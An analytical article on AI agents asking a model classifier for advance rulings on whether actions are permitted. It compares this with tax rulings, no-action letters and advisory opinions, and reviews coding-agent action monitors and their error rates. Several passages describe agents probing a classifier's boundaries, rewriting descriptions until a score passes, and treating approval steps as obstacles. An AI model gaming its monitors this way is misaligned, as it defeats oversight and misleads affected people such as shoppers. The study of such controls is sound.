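# AI agents that ask a model classifier for a ruling before they act

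## The idea of asking before acting

An AI agent is software that takes a general instruction, works out a plan and carries it out, often over many steps and with little supervision. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to read and write ordinary prose. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) treat agents as market participants that set prices, bargain and buy for the people and firms that deploy them. One of their examples is an instruction to make a million dollars on a retail web platform, starting with a hundred thousand. That instruction leaves nearly everything else unspecified, including which of the agent's possible actions would break a rule.

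A language model used as a classifier takes a set of rules and a description of an action, and labels the action permitted or forbidden. When an agent asks for this label before it acts, the question is an advance query and the answer is a ruling. Similar arrangements have long existed for people and companies. A taxpayer can ask for an advance tax ruling, which is the tax authority's written answer on a planned transaction. A company can ask for a no-action letter, in which a regulator's staff state that they would not recommend enforcement on the facts described.

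Suppose a retailer's agent sets prices and prints shelf tickets. The retailer may advertise a "was" price only if it genuinely charged that price for a reasonable period. The agent is considering a promotion that would bring in $20,000. Assume for simplicity that every breach of the rule brings a $100,000 penalty. If the agent puts the chance of a breach at 15 per cent, it expects to lose $15,000 in penalties, so it goes ahead, and three times in twenty it breaks the rule. If it puts the chance at 25 per cent, it drops the promotion, although three times in four the promotion would have been lawful. The agent could avoid both mistakes if it got a reliable answer about whether the promotion was lawful before deciding.

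Without a ruling beforehand, the answer can come very late. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued the supermarket chain Coles in September 2024 over price tickets from 2022 and 2023, and the Federal Court ruled in May 2026. A parallel case against the larger chain, Woolworths, reached a ruling on liability only in December 2026. That judgment, *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Woolworths Group Ltd* (Federal Court of Australia, 2026), runs to 615 paragraphs and deals with a sample of twelve products. The ACCC's former chair, Fels (2026), in *Woolworths misled shoppers. Hundreds of millions in fines could be next*, puts the maximum penalty at 50 million Australian dollars per breach and expects the penalty rulings in 2027. An agent that rewrites thousands of tickets a week cannot wait that long for an answer.

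### Hadfield and Weingast's account of social order

People can also enforce a label without courts or fines. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) tries to explain legal order without assuming a government strong enough to compel obedience, or people who are inclined to obey anyway. In its account, ordinary members of a group punish wrongdoers by refusing to cooperate with them or by damaging their reputations. Punishers lose something by doing this, and it works only if enough of them target the same conduct, so the group needs a shared scheme that marks some conduct as punishable. The source that a group treats as settling the matter is its classification institution, which might be a supreme court, a merchant guild or the elders of a village. An enforcer is anyone who penalizes conduct classed as forbidden, including a trading partner who walks away.

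The formal model behind the account has one seller who trades repeatedly with two buyers and occasionally has a chance to cheat one of them by avoiding the cost of proper performance. Suppose the price is 10 and performing costs 6, so each honest sale earns 4, and the seller values next period's profit at nine-tenths of today's. Cheating one buyer saves 6. If only that buyer boycotts the seller for a period, the seller loses 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so cheating is profitable. If both buyers boycott, the seller loses 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, which is more than cheating saves.

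Joint boycotts are difficult because the buyer who wasn't cheated must give up a worthwhile purchase for the sake of a stranger. In the model, this buyer joins out of self-interest, because boycotting shows the other buyer and the seller that the arrangement still serves it. If it kept buying, they would infer that joint boycotts were over, and the seller could then cheat either buyer freely. The incentive holds only while the institution's labels match the buyer's own idea of cheating often enough to make up for the occasional lost purchase. Both buyers must also know which deliveries count as cheating, since neither can see the other's views on the matter.

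For this reason, Hadfield and Weingast predict that the arrangement will last only if the institution is, among other things, stable, open and clear. These requirements are hard for a language model to meet. If the label changed with the wording of the question, two enforcers could get different answers from the same model, and the boycott would fail.

In notation, a classification scheme is a function

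C: S × A → {0,1}

Here S is the set of possible situations, A is the set of possible actions, and S × A is the set of all pairings of a situation with an action. The function assigns each pairing 1 if the action is permitted in that situation and 0 if it is forbidden. The value depends on the situation as well as the action. For example, putting up a price ticket that reads "was $10, now $9" gets a 1 if the shop charged $10 for the whole of last year, and a 0 if it charged $10 for only a week.

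C determines the label but not the consequences. Enforcers may or may not notice the forbidden ticket, and they decide what to do about it. They also need to know whom to punish, and Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents still lack the identity and registration systems that people and companies have. A boycott will not deter much if the agent can reappear under another name.

### One classifier on both sides

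Suppose a single model computes C for the whole market. When a rival complains about the coffee ticket, the enforcers describe the ticket and its price history to the model and act on the label it returns. The pricing agent can give the same model the same description a week earlier. Unlike a lawyer's opinion, which is one person's forecast of what another will decide, the label the agent receives is the decision itself, made early and based on facts the agent supplied.

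Institutions staffed by people could never offer advance rulings at scale, because each answer takes an official's time and one office can handle only so many questions. The requester (the person, firm or agent that asks) must also disclose plans it might prefer to keep private. A language model largely removes the limits of time and capacity, but the requester must still disclose its plans.

A ruling can accurately predict how the enforcers will judge an action and still be wrong about the rule. If the model misreads "reasonable period", it is likely to misread it in the same way for the agent and for the enforcers. The agent then follows the ruling and escapes punishment, but shoppers are still misled. When one person advises beforehand and another judges afterwards, the judge has a chance to catch the adviser's mistake.

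An agent with no access to the classifier has to guess the ruling, partly from the written rule and partly from what other traders do without being penalized. Language models have been poor at inferring what is allowed from others' behavior. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a newcomer agent in a group that debated exam questions. The established members followed an invented norm, such as replacing "because" with the nonsense word "brimble", and gave the newcomer no useful reply whenever it broke the norm. The newcomer had good reason to learn the norm, because taking part in the debate improved its answers. Newcomers that only kept a record of the last ten debates mostly failed, even with a frontier model. Extra components that directed the agent to look for a norm helped, though unevenly. The agents also copied habits that nobody enforced, and penalties did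 not end this copying. In one case the group required a single symbol, but the agent's statement of the norm added a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish".

The newcomer in that test has a harder task than the pricing agent, because nobody told the newcomer the norm in words. But much of the meaning of "reasonable period" also depends on practice. A pricing agent that studied its competitors' price tickets in Australia in 2022 would have found the two biggest chains raising prices for about four weeks and then advertising a reduction, and it could easily have taken that for the norm.

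A filter that blocks forbidden actions is also different from a ruling. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) separates regimentation, which makes a violation impossible by construction, from enforcement, which detects violations and sanctions them. A ticket printer that rejects every unsupported "was" price is regimentation. After an unfavourable ruling, the agent can still print the ticket, and its owner bears the consequences. Regimentation requires control of the machinery through which the agent acts. The retailer controls its own printer, but its customers and competitors do not, so they can usually rely only on enforcement.

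The same paper notes that software checks building designs against regulations once, before construction, whereas agents that make decisions every day need continuous checks on their behaviour. A ruling made before an agent acts has the same limitation as the design check, because it covers only the plan as described. Somebody still has to check what the agent did afterwards.

### Three questions about a "was" price

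Some queries are easy. If the agent asks whether it may print "was $10, now $8" for a jar of coffee, and the shop has charged $10 at every branch for the past year, the answer is yes.

Other cases are close. Suppose the shop sold the coffee for $8 for a year, then raised the price to $10 after its supplier charged more. Seven weeks later, the agent asks whether it can advertise "was $10, now $9". *Discount Or Deception?* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, reports that in the Coles case the court held about four weeks at the higher price to be too short, but said twelve weeks immediately before the promotion would have been enough. Seven weeks falls between the two. In K&L Gates' reading, twelve weeks is not a fixed threshold, because it reflected Coles's own earlier guardrails for promotions. The court also weighed how Coles had arrived at the price, how high it was and how much of the product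 sold at that price. In the Woolworths case, the Federal Court of Australia considered that prices for packaged groceries were fairly stable, which makes a higher price charged only briefly look less like the normal price. A classifier would need all of this from the agent to give a useful answer about the seven weeks.

In the third query, the agent plans to raise the price of a jar of coffee from $8 to $10 at the six quietest branches for twelve weeks, keep it at $8 everywhere else, and then put up "was $10, now $8" tickets in every branch. The plan satisfies the rule's wording, because the shop will have charged $10 for twelve weeks and a few customers will have paid it. But nearly every shopper who sees the ticket will read about a $2 saving and pay the same $8 as the month before. This is creative compliance, which means arranging conduct to satisfy a rule's wording while defeating its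 purpose.

Fels concludes from the Woolworths judgment that a claim can be literally true and still mislead. ACCC's *Court finds that Coles misled customers over Down Down claims* describes the alleged pattern, in which Coles raised a price by at least 15 per cent for a short time, then offered a "discount" to a price no lower than the original. The court found 13 of the 14 tickets it examined misleading, and the remaining one had no "was" price. But it also accepted that higher supplier costs were behind Coles's increases and, in the later case, that Woolworths had faced real inflationary pressure, so neither case is a clear example of scheming. A classifier that checked only for bad intent would have passed the tickets that misled shoppers.

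That would have been a false permission, where the classifier permits an action that the rule, properly applied, forbids. The quiet-branch scheme would lead to another if the model took "genuinely charged" to mean "charged to somebody". In a false prohibition, the classifier forbids an action that the rule, properly applied, permits. A model that had learned to treat twelve weeks as the minimum for every product might reject a discount ticket for strawberries after a month at one price, although strawberry prices change so often that a month could well be reasonable. The retailer then couldn't run a lawful promotion, and shoppers would miss a real discount.

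"Properly applied" needs a standard outside the classifier, because otherwise the model could never be wrong. A court supplied that standard in the Australian cases. When the model is the classification institution, the nearest equivalent is the judgment of careful people who know the full facts and the rule's purpose. A false permission is an error in the answer, so even an honest requester can receive one, whereas creative compliance is something the requester does.

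An agent that can ask whenever it likes may ask once and follow the answer. It may also ask about seven weeks, then six, then five, and then five weeks with fewer branches, until it finds the shortest and cheapest price rise that the classifier will allow. This is boundary probing, which means asking a series of varied questions to find where permitted conduct ends, and any one of those questions may look innocent. Whether asking is good for a market therefore depends on whether it improves compliance, whether it invites boundary probing, and what can limit the probing without making honest questions useless.

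## How people and companies obtain rulings in advance

Tax authorities, securities regulators, health officials and some courts answer questions about conduct that has not happened yet. Their procedures differ in who answers, how long the answer takes and whether it is binding.

### The US private letter ruling

In the United States, an advance tax ruling is usually a private letter ruling from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS reissues its procedure for these rulings every year and published the 2026 version in its *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2025). Most requests concern a planned transaction, but the IRS will generally also rule on a completed one if it receives the request before the tax return.

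Suppose a company owns a chain of hardware shops and a paint factory, and it wants to hand the factory to its shareholders as a separate company. If this counts as a tax-free spin-off, nobody owes tax at the time of the transfer; otherwise, the company and its shareholders could both face large tax bills.

The company can begin with a pre-submission conference, where it discusses the plan with IRS lawyers. It must identify itself and intend to file a request. Nothing the lawyers say at the conference binds the IRS.

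In its formal request, the company describes the transaction, gives its business reasons, supplies the relevant contracts and accounts, and explains how each material fact bears on the question. It must cite the legal authorities that support its position, and the IRS strongly encourages it to discuss those that don't. It must also disclose whether it or a related company has raised the same or a similar issue before, including in a request it later withdrew. Finally, an officer with personal knowledge of the facts, not the company's lawyer, must sign a declaration under penalties of perjury that the request contains all the relevant facts and that they are true.

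The IRS estimates that applicants spend an average of 80 hours on paperwork. That average also covers determination letters, which are simpler and address questions that existing law already answers. The standard fee for a letter ruling is $43,700. It falls to $9,775 for taxpayers with gross income of at least $400,000 but under $10 million, and to $3,450 for those with less than $400,000. Legal fees are extra. The retailer whose promotion would bring in $20,000 could not justify paying the standard fee.

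Lawyers in the office of the IRS Chief Counsel decide the request. Within 21 days of the request reaching the right branch, a lawyer there contacts the company and, where possible, says whether the branch is inclined to rule for it, against it or not at all. The lawyer can mention minor changes that would lead to a favourable ruling, but will not redesign the deal. If essential information is missing, the company normally has 21 days to supply it. If it misses that deadline, the branch closes the file and charges another fee to reopen it. The company has a right to one conference, attended by someone with authority to sign the ruling, but no right to appeal to a more senior official.

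Before issuing an adverse ruling, the branch tells the company and gives it ten days to withdraw its request. A company that withdraws avoids an adverse letter, but the lawyers generally notify the officials who examine its tax returns and may share their view of the issue. They generally do not notify these officials if the company states in writing that it has abandoned the transaction, or if the lawyers had not yet reached an adverse view.

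If the request succeeds, the company receives a signed letter about that one transaction. It attaches the letter to its tax return, and the examiner later checks that the company described the facts accurately and carried out the deal substantially as proposed. The company can ordinarily rely on the letter, subject to conditions, but a competitor with an identical plan cannot.

The agency may also refuse to answer. In 2015 Yahoo asked for a ruling on a plan to spin off its stake in the Chinese company Alibaba, and the IRS declined. Yahoo had a legal opinion in its favour, but billions of dollars of tax were at stake, and it dropped the plan that December.

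#### Waiting times and numbers

The IRS sets no general deadline for a letter ruling. Tax lawyers commonly allow about six months, and the IRS aims for twelve weeks on its fast track for corporate transactions. The wait depends heavily on staffing. In *A Depleted IRS May Turn to Expedited Processes*, the law firm Skadden expected the agency's lawyers to give priority to guidance on new tax legislation, leaving fewer resources for letter rulings. In May 2026 the IRS announced that it would again rule on individual "significant issues" within a corporate transaction, and practitioners expected more companies to apply, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS ‘Significant-Issue’ Move Hailed as Boost for Letter Rulings* (2026).

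An advance pricing agreement is similar to a letter ruling but more elaborate, and it can take years. A multinational uses one to settle with the tax authority how its subsidiaries will price the goods and services they sell to each other. The IRS charges $121,600 for a new agreement. The tax news site RegFollower reports that the median agreement took 41.6 months in 2025, up from 33.5 the year before. Over the same period, the staff of the IRS office that handles these agreements fell from 126 to 108, while applications rose from 169 to 178.

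It is hard to find out how many letter rulings the IRS issues because its *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025* does not list them separately. The book records 4,741 closed cases of "guidance and assistance" in the 2025 fiscal year, but this category also includes published guidance, treaties, legislation and training. The office that deals with spin-offs and reorganizations closed 180 such cases. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *IRS User Fees* (2024) cites an IRS table on tax-exempt organizations in reporting that requests fell from 1,228 in 2014 to 48 in 2023, so these figures are probably of little use for judging letter rulings as a whole.

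Whatever the exact count, it is small for a country with well over a hundred million taxpayers. Givati (2009) found in *Resolving Legal Uncertainty* that taxpayers seldom use advance rulings despite considerable legal uncertainty, and attributed this to strategic disadvantages of asking for one.

### Free rulings in Australia

Australia has a similar system, but the Australian Taxation Office charges nothing for a private ruling and aims to answer within 28 days of receiving all the information it needs. It issues thousands of rulings a year, many to individuals.

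The applicant also has more power over the process. Under the *Taxation Administration Act 1953*, an applicant who has waited 60 days can require the office to decide. If another 30 days pass without a ruling, the applicant can submit a draft of the ruling it wants and start a formal objection. A taxpayer can also object to an unfavourable ruling, and then take the matter to a tribunal or the Federal Court. An American company in the same position would usually have to go ahead with the transaction, file its return and dispute the tax afterwards.

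So a government that charges a high fee for a ruling could choose to charge a low one. But even a 28-day wait is far too long for the retailer's pricing agent.

### No-action letters from the SEC

A company that fears its plan might break a securities rule can write to the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. The letter names the parties, sets out the facts and explains why the plan is lawful or harmless. The SEC charges no fee. Staff lawyers in the relevant division often call with questions and may ask for a revised letter. The process can take weeks or many months, and the staff can decline to answer.

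A favourable reply is usually short. The staff say they would not recommend enforcement, but they speak only for themselves and do not say whether the plan is lawful. The agency's commissioners could still bring a case, an investor could sue, and a court could find a violation.

In practice, the letters have carried more weight than that. *Judicial Reliance on Regulatory Interpretations in SEC No-Action Letters* (Nagy, 1998) found that federal judges often deferred to the staff's reading of the law. This is odd, because staff write the letters on the basis of one side's facts, often with little reasoning. Such deference may be less common now that the Supreme Court, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), has told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to agencies.

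Courts have also disagreed about whether anyone can challenge such a letter. The traditional view is that courts cannot review informal staff advice because it decides nothing. The federal appeals court in New York took roughly this position in *Amalgamated Clothing and Textile Workers Union v. SEC* (1994). The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, took the opposite view in *Clarke v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2023). Staff at the commodities regulator had given a no-action letter in 2014 to PredictIt, a small market in which people trade on election results. In 2022 they withdrew it and told the market to wind down. The regulator argued that its staff's letter bound nobody and that the court could not review its withdrawal. The Fifth Circuit held that it could, because the withdrawal had real consequences for the market's operators and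 users. It also found that the staff had probably acted unlawfully by giving no adequate reasons.

*Clarke* concerned a different regulator's withdrawal of a letter, so it does not settle whether an outsider can challenge the SEC's decision to grant one. A shareholder group brought such a challenge in the same court over a letter to the supermarket company Kroger. The court dismissed the case as moot in 2024 because Kroger had put the group's proposal to a vote anyway.

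#### The SEC staff stop answering

The Kroger letter concerned a shareholder proposal, the most common subject of no-action letters. A shareholder who meets certain conditions can require a company to print a proposal in the voting materials for its annual meeting. SEC Rule 14a-8 lets the company leave the proposal out on listed grounds, such as that it deals with ordinary business. For decades, companies that wanted to exclude a proposal first asked the SEC staff for a no-action letter, typically a few hundred times a year.

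On November 17, 2025, SEC staff largely withdrew from reviewing companies' plans to exclude shareholder proposals. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Staff Issues Statement Revising Its Role in the Shareholder Proposal Process* (2025) explains that the change applied to the season from October 2025 to September 2026 and to every ground for exclusion except one. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the exception covered proposals that are not a proper subject for shareholder action under state law. Covington's *Atlas Shrugged* (2025) warned that the change brought new uncertainty to a decades-old practice.

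Companies could still get a limited letter from the staff, according to the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026). If a company or its lawyer stated without qualification that the company had a reasonable basis for leaving the proposal out, the staff would reply that they did not object, "based solely" on that statement. The company learned nothing about the rule from such a letter, because the staff had not examined the question.

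On August 14, 2026, the SEC staff stopped answering requests under Rule 14a-8 on any ground and stopped sending letters of non-objection, until they announce otherwise. This ended the remaining exception, which nobody had used during the season. The staff wanted the time to review companies' filings and pointed to the large body of guidance already available. Companies must still notify the SEC when they intend to exclude a shareholder proposal, but they now have to judge for themselves whether the rule allows it. A shareholder who disagrees has one main remedy, which is to sue.

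The change does not affect no-action letters on other subjects, but it shows how easily this kind of service can end. The staff had never been obliged to respond, and their decision to stop took effect immediately.

### Advisory opinions from courts and agencies

An advisory opinion is a statement of the law given outside a live dispute. US federal courts have refused to give them since 1793, when President Washington's government sent the Supreme Court justices 29 questions about American neutrality in the war between Britain and France. The justices declined, replying that the Constitution separates the branches of government and that judges of a court of last resort should not decide such questions outside court.

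Later cases added two practical reasons. In *Muskrat v. United States* (1911), Congress had authorized a few named members of the Cherokee Nation to sue the government so that the Supreme Court could rule on the validity of certain earlier statutes. The Court refused because the government had no interest opposed to theirs and the suit was a request for advice. In *United States v. Fruehauf* (1961), the Court explained that a question is not precisely framed without a concrete dispute, and that nobody explores every side of it unless there are opposing parties.

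If a judge heard only from the retailer about its scheme to raise the price of coffee at six quiet branches, the retailer could emphasize the twelve weeks at the higher price and the customers who paid it. A lawyer for the shoppers would ask how many jars those branches sold.

Federal courts sometimes rule before anyone has broken the law. A party to a real dispute can ask for a declaratory judgment, which states the parties' rights without ordering anyone to do anything. In *MedImmune v. Genentech* (2007), the Supreme Court allowed a drug company to challenge a patent while it kept paying royalties under protest, so it did not have to stop paying and risk heavy damages first. Unlike a person asking for an advisory opinion, the company had an opponent in court.

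Canada's *Supreme Court Act* allows the federal government to refer important legal questions to the Supreme Court, which hears argument and gives reasons as it would in an ordinary appeal. In *Reference re Secession of Quebec*, the government asked whether Quebec could leave Canada unilaterally. Quebec's government refused to take part, so the Court appointed a lawyer to argue the other side. The Court noted that the US restriction on advisory opinions comes from the US Constitution and that Canada's has no equivalent. It answered in August 1998, almost two years after the government asked. The Court can decline a question that is too vague or isn't really legal. Canadian governments treat these opinions as settling the law, although formally they are only advice.

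Advisory opinions give UN bodies a way to get legal answers from the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, since only states can be parties to its ordinary cases. The General Assembly and the Security Council can ask about any legal question, and other authorized bodies can ask about matters within their own work. States and organizations then file arguments on all sides. In March 2023, the General Assembly asked about states' duties on climate change, and the court answered in July 2025. The opinions are not binding, and the court has given only about thirty since it opened in 1946.

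#### The health department's kickback opinions

Government agencies also use "advisory opinion" to mean something much closer to a tax ruling. The US anti-kickback statute makes it a crime to pay for referrals of patients covered by federal programmes such as Medicare. The wording is broad enough to cover some harmless arrangements, such as a clinic offering patients free transport. In 1996 Congress therefore required the Department of Health and Human Services to answer questions about particular arrangements, which its inspector general does.

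The requester must be a party to the arrangement or intend in good faith to become one. It describes the arrangement in full, certifies that the description is true and pays for the staff time spent on the answer. The office has ten working days to accept the request, decline it or ask for more information. Once it accepts, it has 60 days to issue an opinion, not counting time spent waiting for the requester. It must by law consult the Department of Justice, and it cannot rule on whether a price is fair market value. In recent years it has issued about 6 to 24 opinions a year. Each opinion binds the requester and the office's own department.

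In many favourable opinions, the office says it will not impose penalties but does not find the arrangement lawful. It concludes that the arrangement could amount to a kickback if the parties had the wrong intent, but that the risk of abuse is low. In 2019 the drug company Pfizer asked whether it could cover Medicare patients' share of the cost of a heart drug priced at $225,000 a year. The office issued an unfavourable opinion in September 2020, saying that paying the patients directly could violate the statute, and a federal appeals court later agreed with its reading of the law.

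| Procedure | Who decides | Usual time | Official charge | Who is bound | Number a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US private letter ruling | IRS lawyers | About six months | $43,700, or less for smaller taxpayers | The IRS, with exceptions | No separate official count |
| Australian private ruling | Tax office staff | Target of 28 days | None | The tax office | Thousands |
| SEC no-action letter | SEC staff | Weeks to months | None | Nobody | A few hundred before November 2025, far fewer now |
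| US anti-kickback opinion | Health department's inspector general | 60 days plus pauses | Cost of staff time | The department and the requester | About 6 to 24 |
| Canadian reference | Supreme Court judges | One to two years | None | Nobody formally | Usually one or none |
| International Court of Justice opinion | The court's judges | Often one to two and a half years | None | Nobody | Less than one on average |

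### What a query to a model has in common with these procedures

Querying a classifier in advance is most like requesting a letter ruling from the IRS. In both cases, one party describes its own plan, nobody argues against it, and the answer applies only to that plan. One difference is that the IRS requires a company officer to swear to the facts, and its lawyers spend weeks asking for whatever is missing. A classifier that returns a label in seconds does neither unless someone has built those steps in.

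A model's ruling, like a no-action letter, is a forecast of likely enforcement. The SEC staff's forecast can be wrong because commissioners and judges decide independently. That risk is smaller when the enforcers consult the same model. A model's rulings could also be as empty as the no-action letters of the 2025–2026 season if the model simply accepted the requester's assurance that the plan had a reasonable basis.

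The American courts' objections to advisory opinions apply almost unchanged, because a query involves no dispute and no opponent. The Canadian remedy would be easy to copy by having a second model argue for the shoppers before the classifier answers. This would take a little more computing time, whereas the Supreme Court had to find and brief a lawyer. The second model might not catch as much as a real opponent, because it would still have only the information the requester had disclosed.

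The human procedures also allow more answers than "permitted" and "forbidden". An official can decline to rule, suggest a small change, or conclude that an arrangement may break the law but deserves no penalty. The function C cannot return any of these answers. A working system would probably need at least a way to decline to rule when it has too few facts.

Because a model is fast and costs almost nothing to ask, the retailer's agent could check every ticket, including ones worth a few dollars. But if the classifier wrongly permits a misleading ticket, no office is responsible unless the model's operator, or the group that adopted the model as its judge, has agreed beforehand to answer for its mistakes. A letter ruling, by contrast, comes from an identifiable office with the authority to give it, and if the IRS later revokes it retroactively by letter, it must give its reasons, except in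 fraud cases.

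## How an AI agent would put a question to a model

In the borderline coffee case from earlier, the pricing agent proposes to print "was $10, now $9" seven weeks after the shop raised the price from $8.

The agent must first notice that it has a question. A ticket that reads "$9" raises no question, but adding the word "was" makes a rule apply, and that rule does not specify whether seven weeks is a reasonable period. The agent then writes a description. A useful description gives the exact wording of the ticket, the dated prices at each branch, the number of jars sold at each price and the reason for the increase.

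The classifier reads the description alongside the rules, which must be the ones that apply to the case. A chain with shops in Australia and New Zealand, for example, has to follow two sets of consumer law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving AI systems a regularly updated knowledge base for each jurisdiction, which the systems could query when making a decision.

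A model can return a one-word verdict, or a score with reasons. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) describes a system that checks texts against thirteen legal instruments that apply in Quebec. It scores each text from 0, for a grave violation, to 1, for no identifiable violation, and explains the score. If a text scores 0.80 or less, the model uses the explanation to rewrite it and then scores it again, up to three times. If the text still fails, the model writes a summary for a human reviewer. In a test of only fifteen texts, the system separated the lawful texts from the unlawful ones without a mistake.

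Suppose the coffee ticket scores 0.6, with the explanation that seven weeks is short for a product whose price rarely changes. The agent can print the ticket anyway. It can change the plan by keeping the $10 price for another five weeks or printing "$9" without the "was". It can also drop the promotion or ask the shop's manager.

Automatic rewriting is riskier here than in the Quebec system. That system judges the text itself, so a better text is a real improvement. If the pricing agent rewrites its description until the score passes 0.80 without changing the prices, shoppers still get the same misleading ticket.

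An agent could also do the checking itself. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent read four layers of rules before every consequential action, from organization-wide rules to rules for the particular situation, and then proceed, correct its plan or refer the matter to a person. This avoids a call to a second model, but the agent whose job is to make money then also decides whether the promotion is lawful.

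### Model Specification Institutions

Somebody has to write the rules the classifier applies and settle what they mean. The most direct proposal is to create Model Specification Institutions, which would set standards of conduct for AI agents and answer the agents' questions about those standards. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell propose this in an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

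Citizens' assemblies, expert panels, juries and oversight boards would write and maintain a central specification document. Their members would be chosen through democratic procedures, not by AI companies, much as the law determines how a court picks a jury. Because general language leaves gaps, these bodies would also publish examples of conduct that meets the standard. They would also supply reward models, programs that score an agent's behaviour during training. An agent could learn from this material in advance, consult the document when it acts, or send a question through a real-time interface.

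For hard questions, the interface could consult a human jury or a model that predicts the jury's decision. The institution would regularly put actual cases to a jury to keep the predictions accurate. In the coffee example, a retail group might ask panels of shoppers and shopkeepers to judge several hundred price tickets, and train a model on their votes. The model could rule on the seven-week ticket in seconds. The group could send one query in a hundred to a live panel and compare the panel's vote with the model's prediction.

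One example in the essay is an association of retailers whose agents choose suppliers. A local official urges one retailer to drop a supplier who opposed the official's re-election. If the association's document commits members to resisting political pressure, an agent can probably infer the answer from it. If the official instead objects that the supplier insulted a wealthy resident, the document may not be enough, and the agent would need more detailed examples or a jury's view. Retailers could choose whether to join. A government could also run an institution of this kind and require agents to respect the law, with an interface they could use to check, for example, whether a court order is valid.

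Nobody has built this design at scale, and the predicted jury is its least certain part. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had language models play individual jurors in controversial criminal cases. The simulated jurors tended to stick to their first impressions, and an emotional statement from the defendant could help or backfire. Human jurors show similar tendencies, but they also argue with one another before they decide, which the study did not simulate. A model that predicts a jury's view of a price ticket would usually get its first impression from the retailer's agent.

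### Classifiers that already judge agents' actions

The closest working systems check the actions of coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer. These systems apply security rules and the user's instructions instead of consumer law, but they also take a proposed action and return a verdict before the agent carries it out.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes auto mode, which checks the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Low-risk actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, skip the check. Other actions go to a separate classifier before they run. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the action at length and makes the final decision. The classifier's instructions list more than twenty kinds of forbidden action, such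 as mass deletion of stored data, along with some exceptions, and tell it to consider what the user authorized. A denial goes back to the agent with a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and the user takes over. By November 2026 auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

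OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do little damage. When it needs to act outside the sandbox, it requests approval, and a second agent grants or refuses it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two roles are separate because training pushes the main agent to finish its task, so it may treat an approval step as one more obstacle. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the second agent approved 713 of the other 720. After a refusal, the main agent must find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user. In the snapshot, it found another path after four of the seven refusals and stopped after three.

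Both companies have published error rates:

| Classifier | False permissions | False prohibitions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first stage alone | 6.6% of 52 real actions that overstepped the user's wishes; 1.8% of 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 8.5% of 10,000 real actions |
| Claude Code, both stages | 17% of the same 52 actions; 5.7% of the same leaks | 0.4% of the same 10,000 actions |
| Codex reviewer | 9.7% of synthetic actions that overstepped the user's wishes | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |

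The 17 per cent figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, a user's request to "clean up" a set of code changes does not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. "Reasonable period" is also a vague phrase, and it is similarly difficult to decide how far it extends.

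The second stage led Claude Code's classifier to block far fewer acceptable actions, but it also more than doubled the share of overreaching actions the classifier allowed. A retail group would face the same trade-off between blocking lawful discounts and allowing misleading ones.

The figure for the Codex reviewer's false prohibitions is accurate only if users were right to approve those requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In a controlled study, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. Only 13.6 per cent rejected it, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts. They had less at stake than people working on their own projects. Still, a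 shop manager who had to approve price tickets all day would probably tire in the same way, so an agent should refer only a few cases to a person.

Even if a classifier rarely blocks lawful actions, many of its refusals can be mistaken. Suppose a classifier for price tickets had Claude Code's two-stage error rates, and 100 of 10,000 proposed tickets were unlawful. It would block 83 of the unlawful tickets and let 17 through, but it would also block about 40 lawful ones. Nearly a third of its refusals would be mistaken, compared with about one in 580 of its permissions. A retailer that received a refusal would therefore have good reason to ask for a second review.

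#### Models that take any written policy

Claude Code's classifier comes with a standard set of rules that users can adjust. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, instead takes both the policy and the text to judge from the developer. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* contrasts it with traditional classifiers, which need retraining whenever the policy changes. A retail group using such a model could rewrite its definition of "reasonable period" and get rulings under the new wording the same day.

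The accuracy of gpt-oss-safeguard is harder to judge. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested the model against several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if every label was right. The larger version got 46.3 per cent of the texts right. If there were ten policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right 92.6 per cent of the time on each policy would get about the same result.

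On two other sets of examples, the larger version had F1 scores of 82.9 and 79.3 per cent. An F1 score combines the share of flagged texts that broke the policy with the share of policy-breaking texts that the model flagged, so it does not show whether the model wrongly permitted or wrongly prohibited texts more often. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can do better than this model does by reading the policy.

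The model writes out its reasoning, which can include invented content that does not match the policy. If the reasoning wrongly cites a twelve-week minimum, an agent using it to fix a rejected plan might wait five weeks unnecessarily.

### Whether the agent must ask and obey

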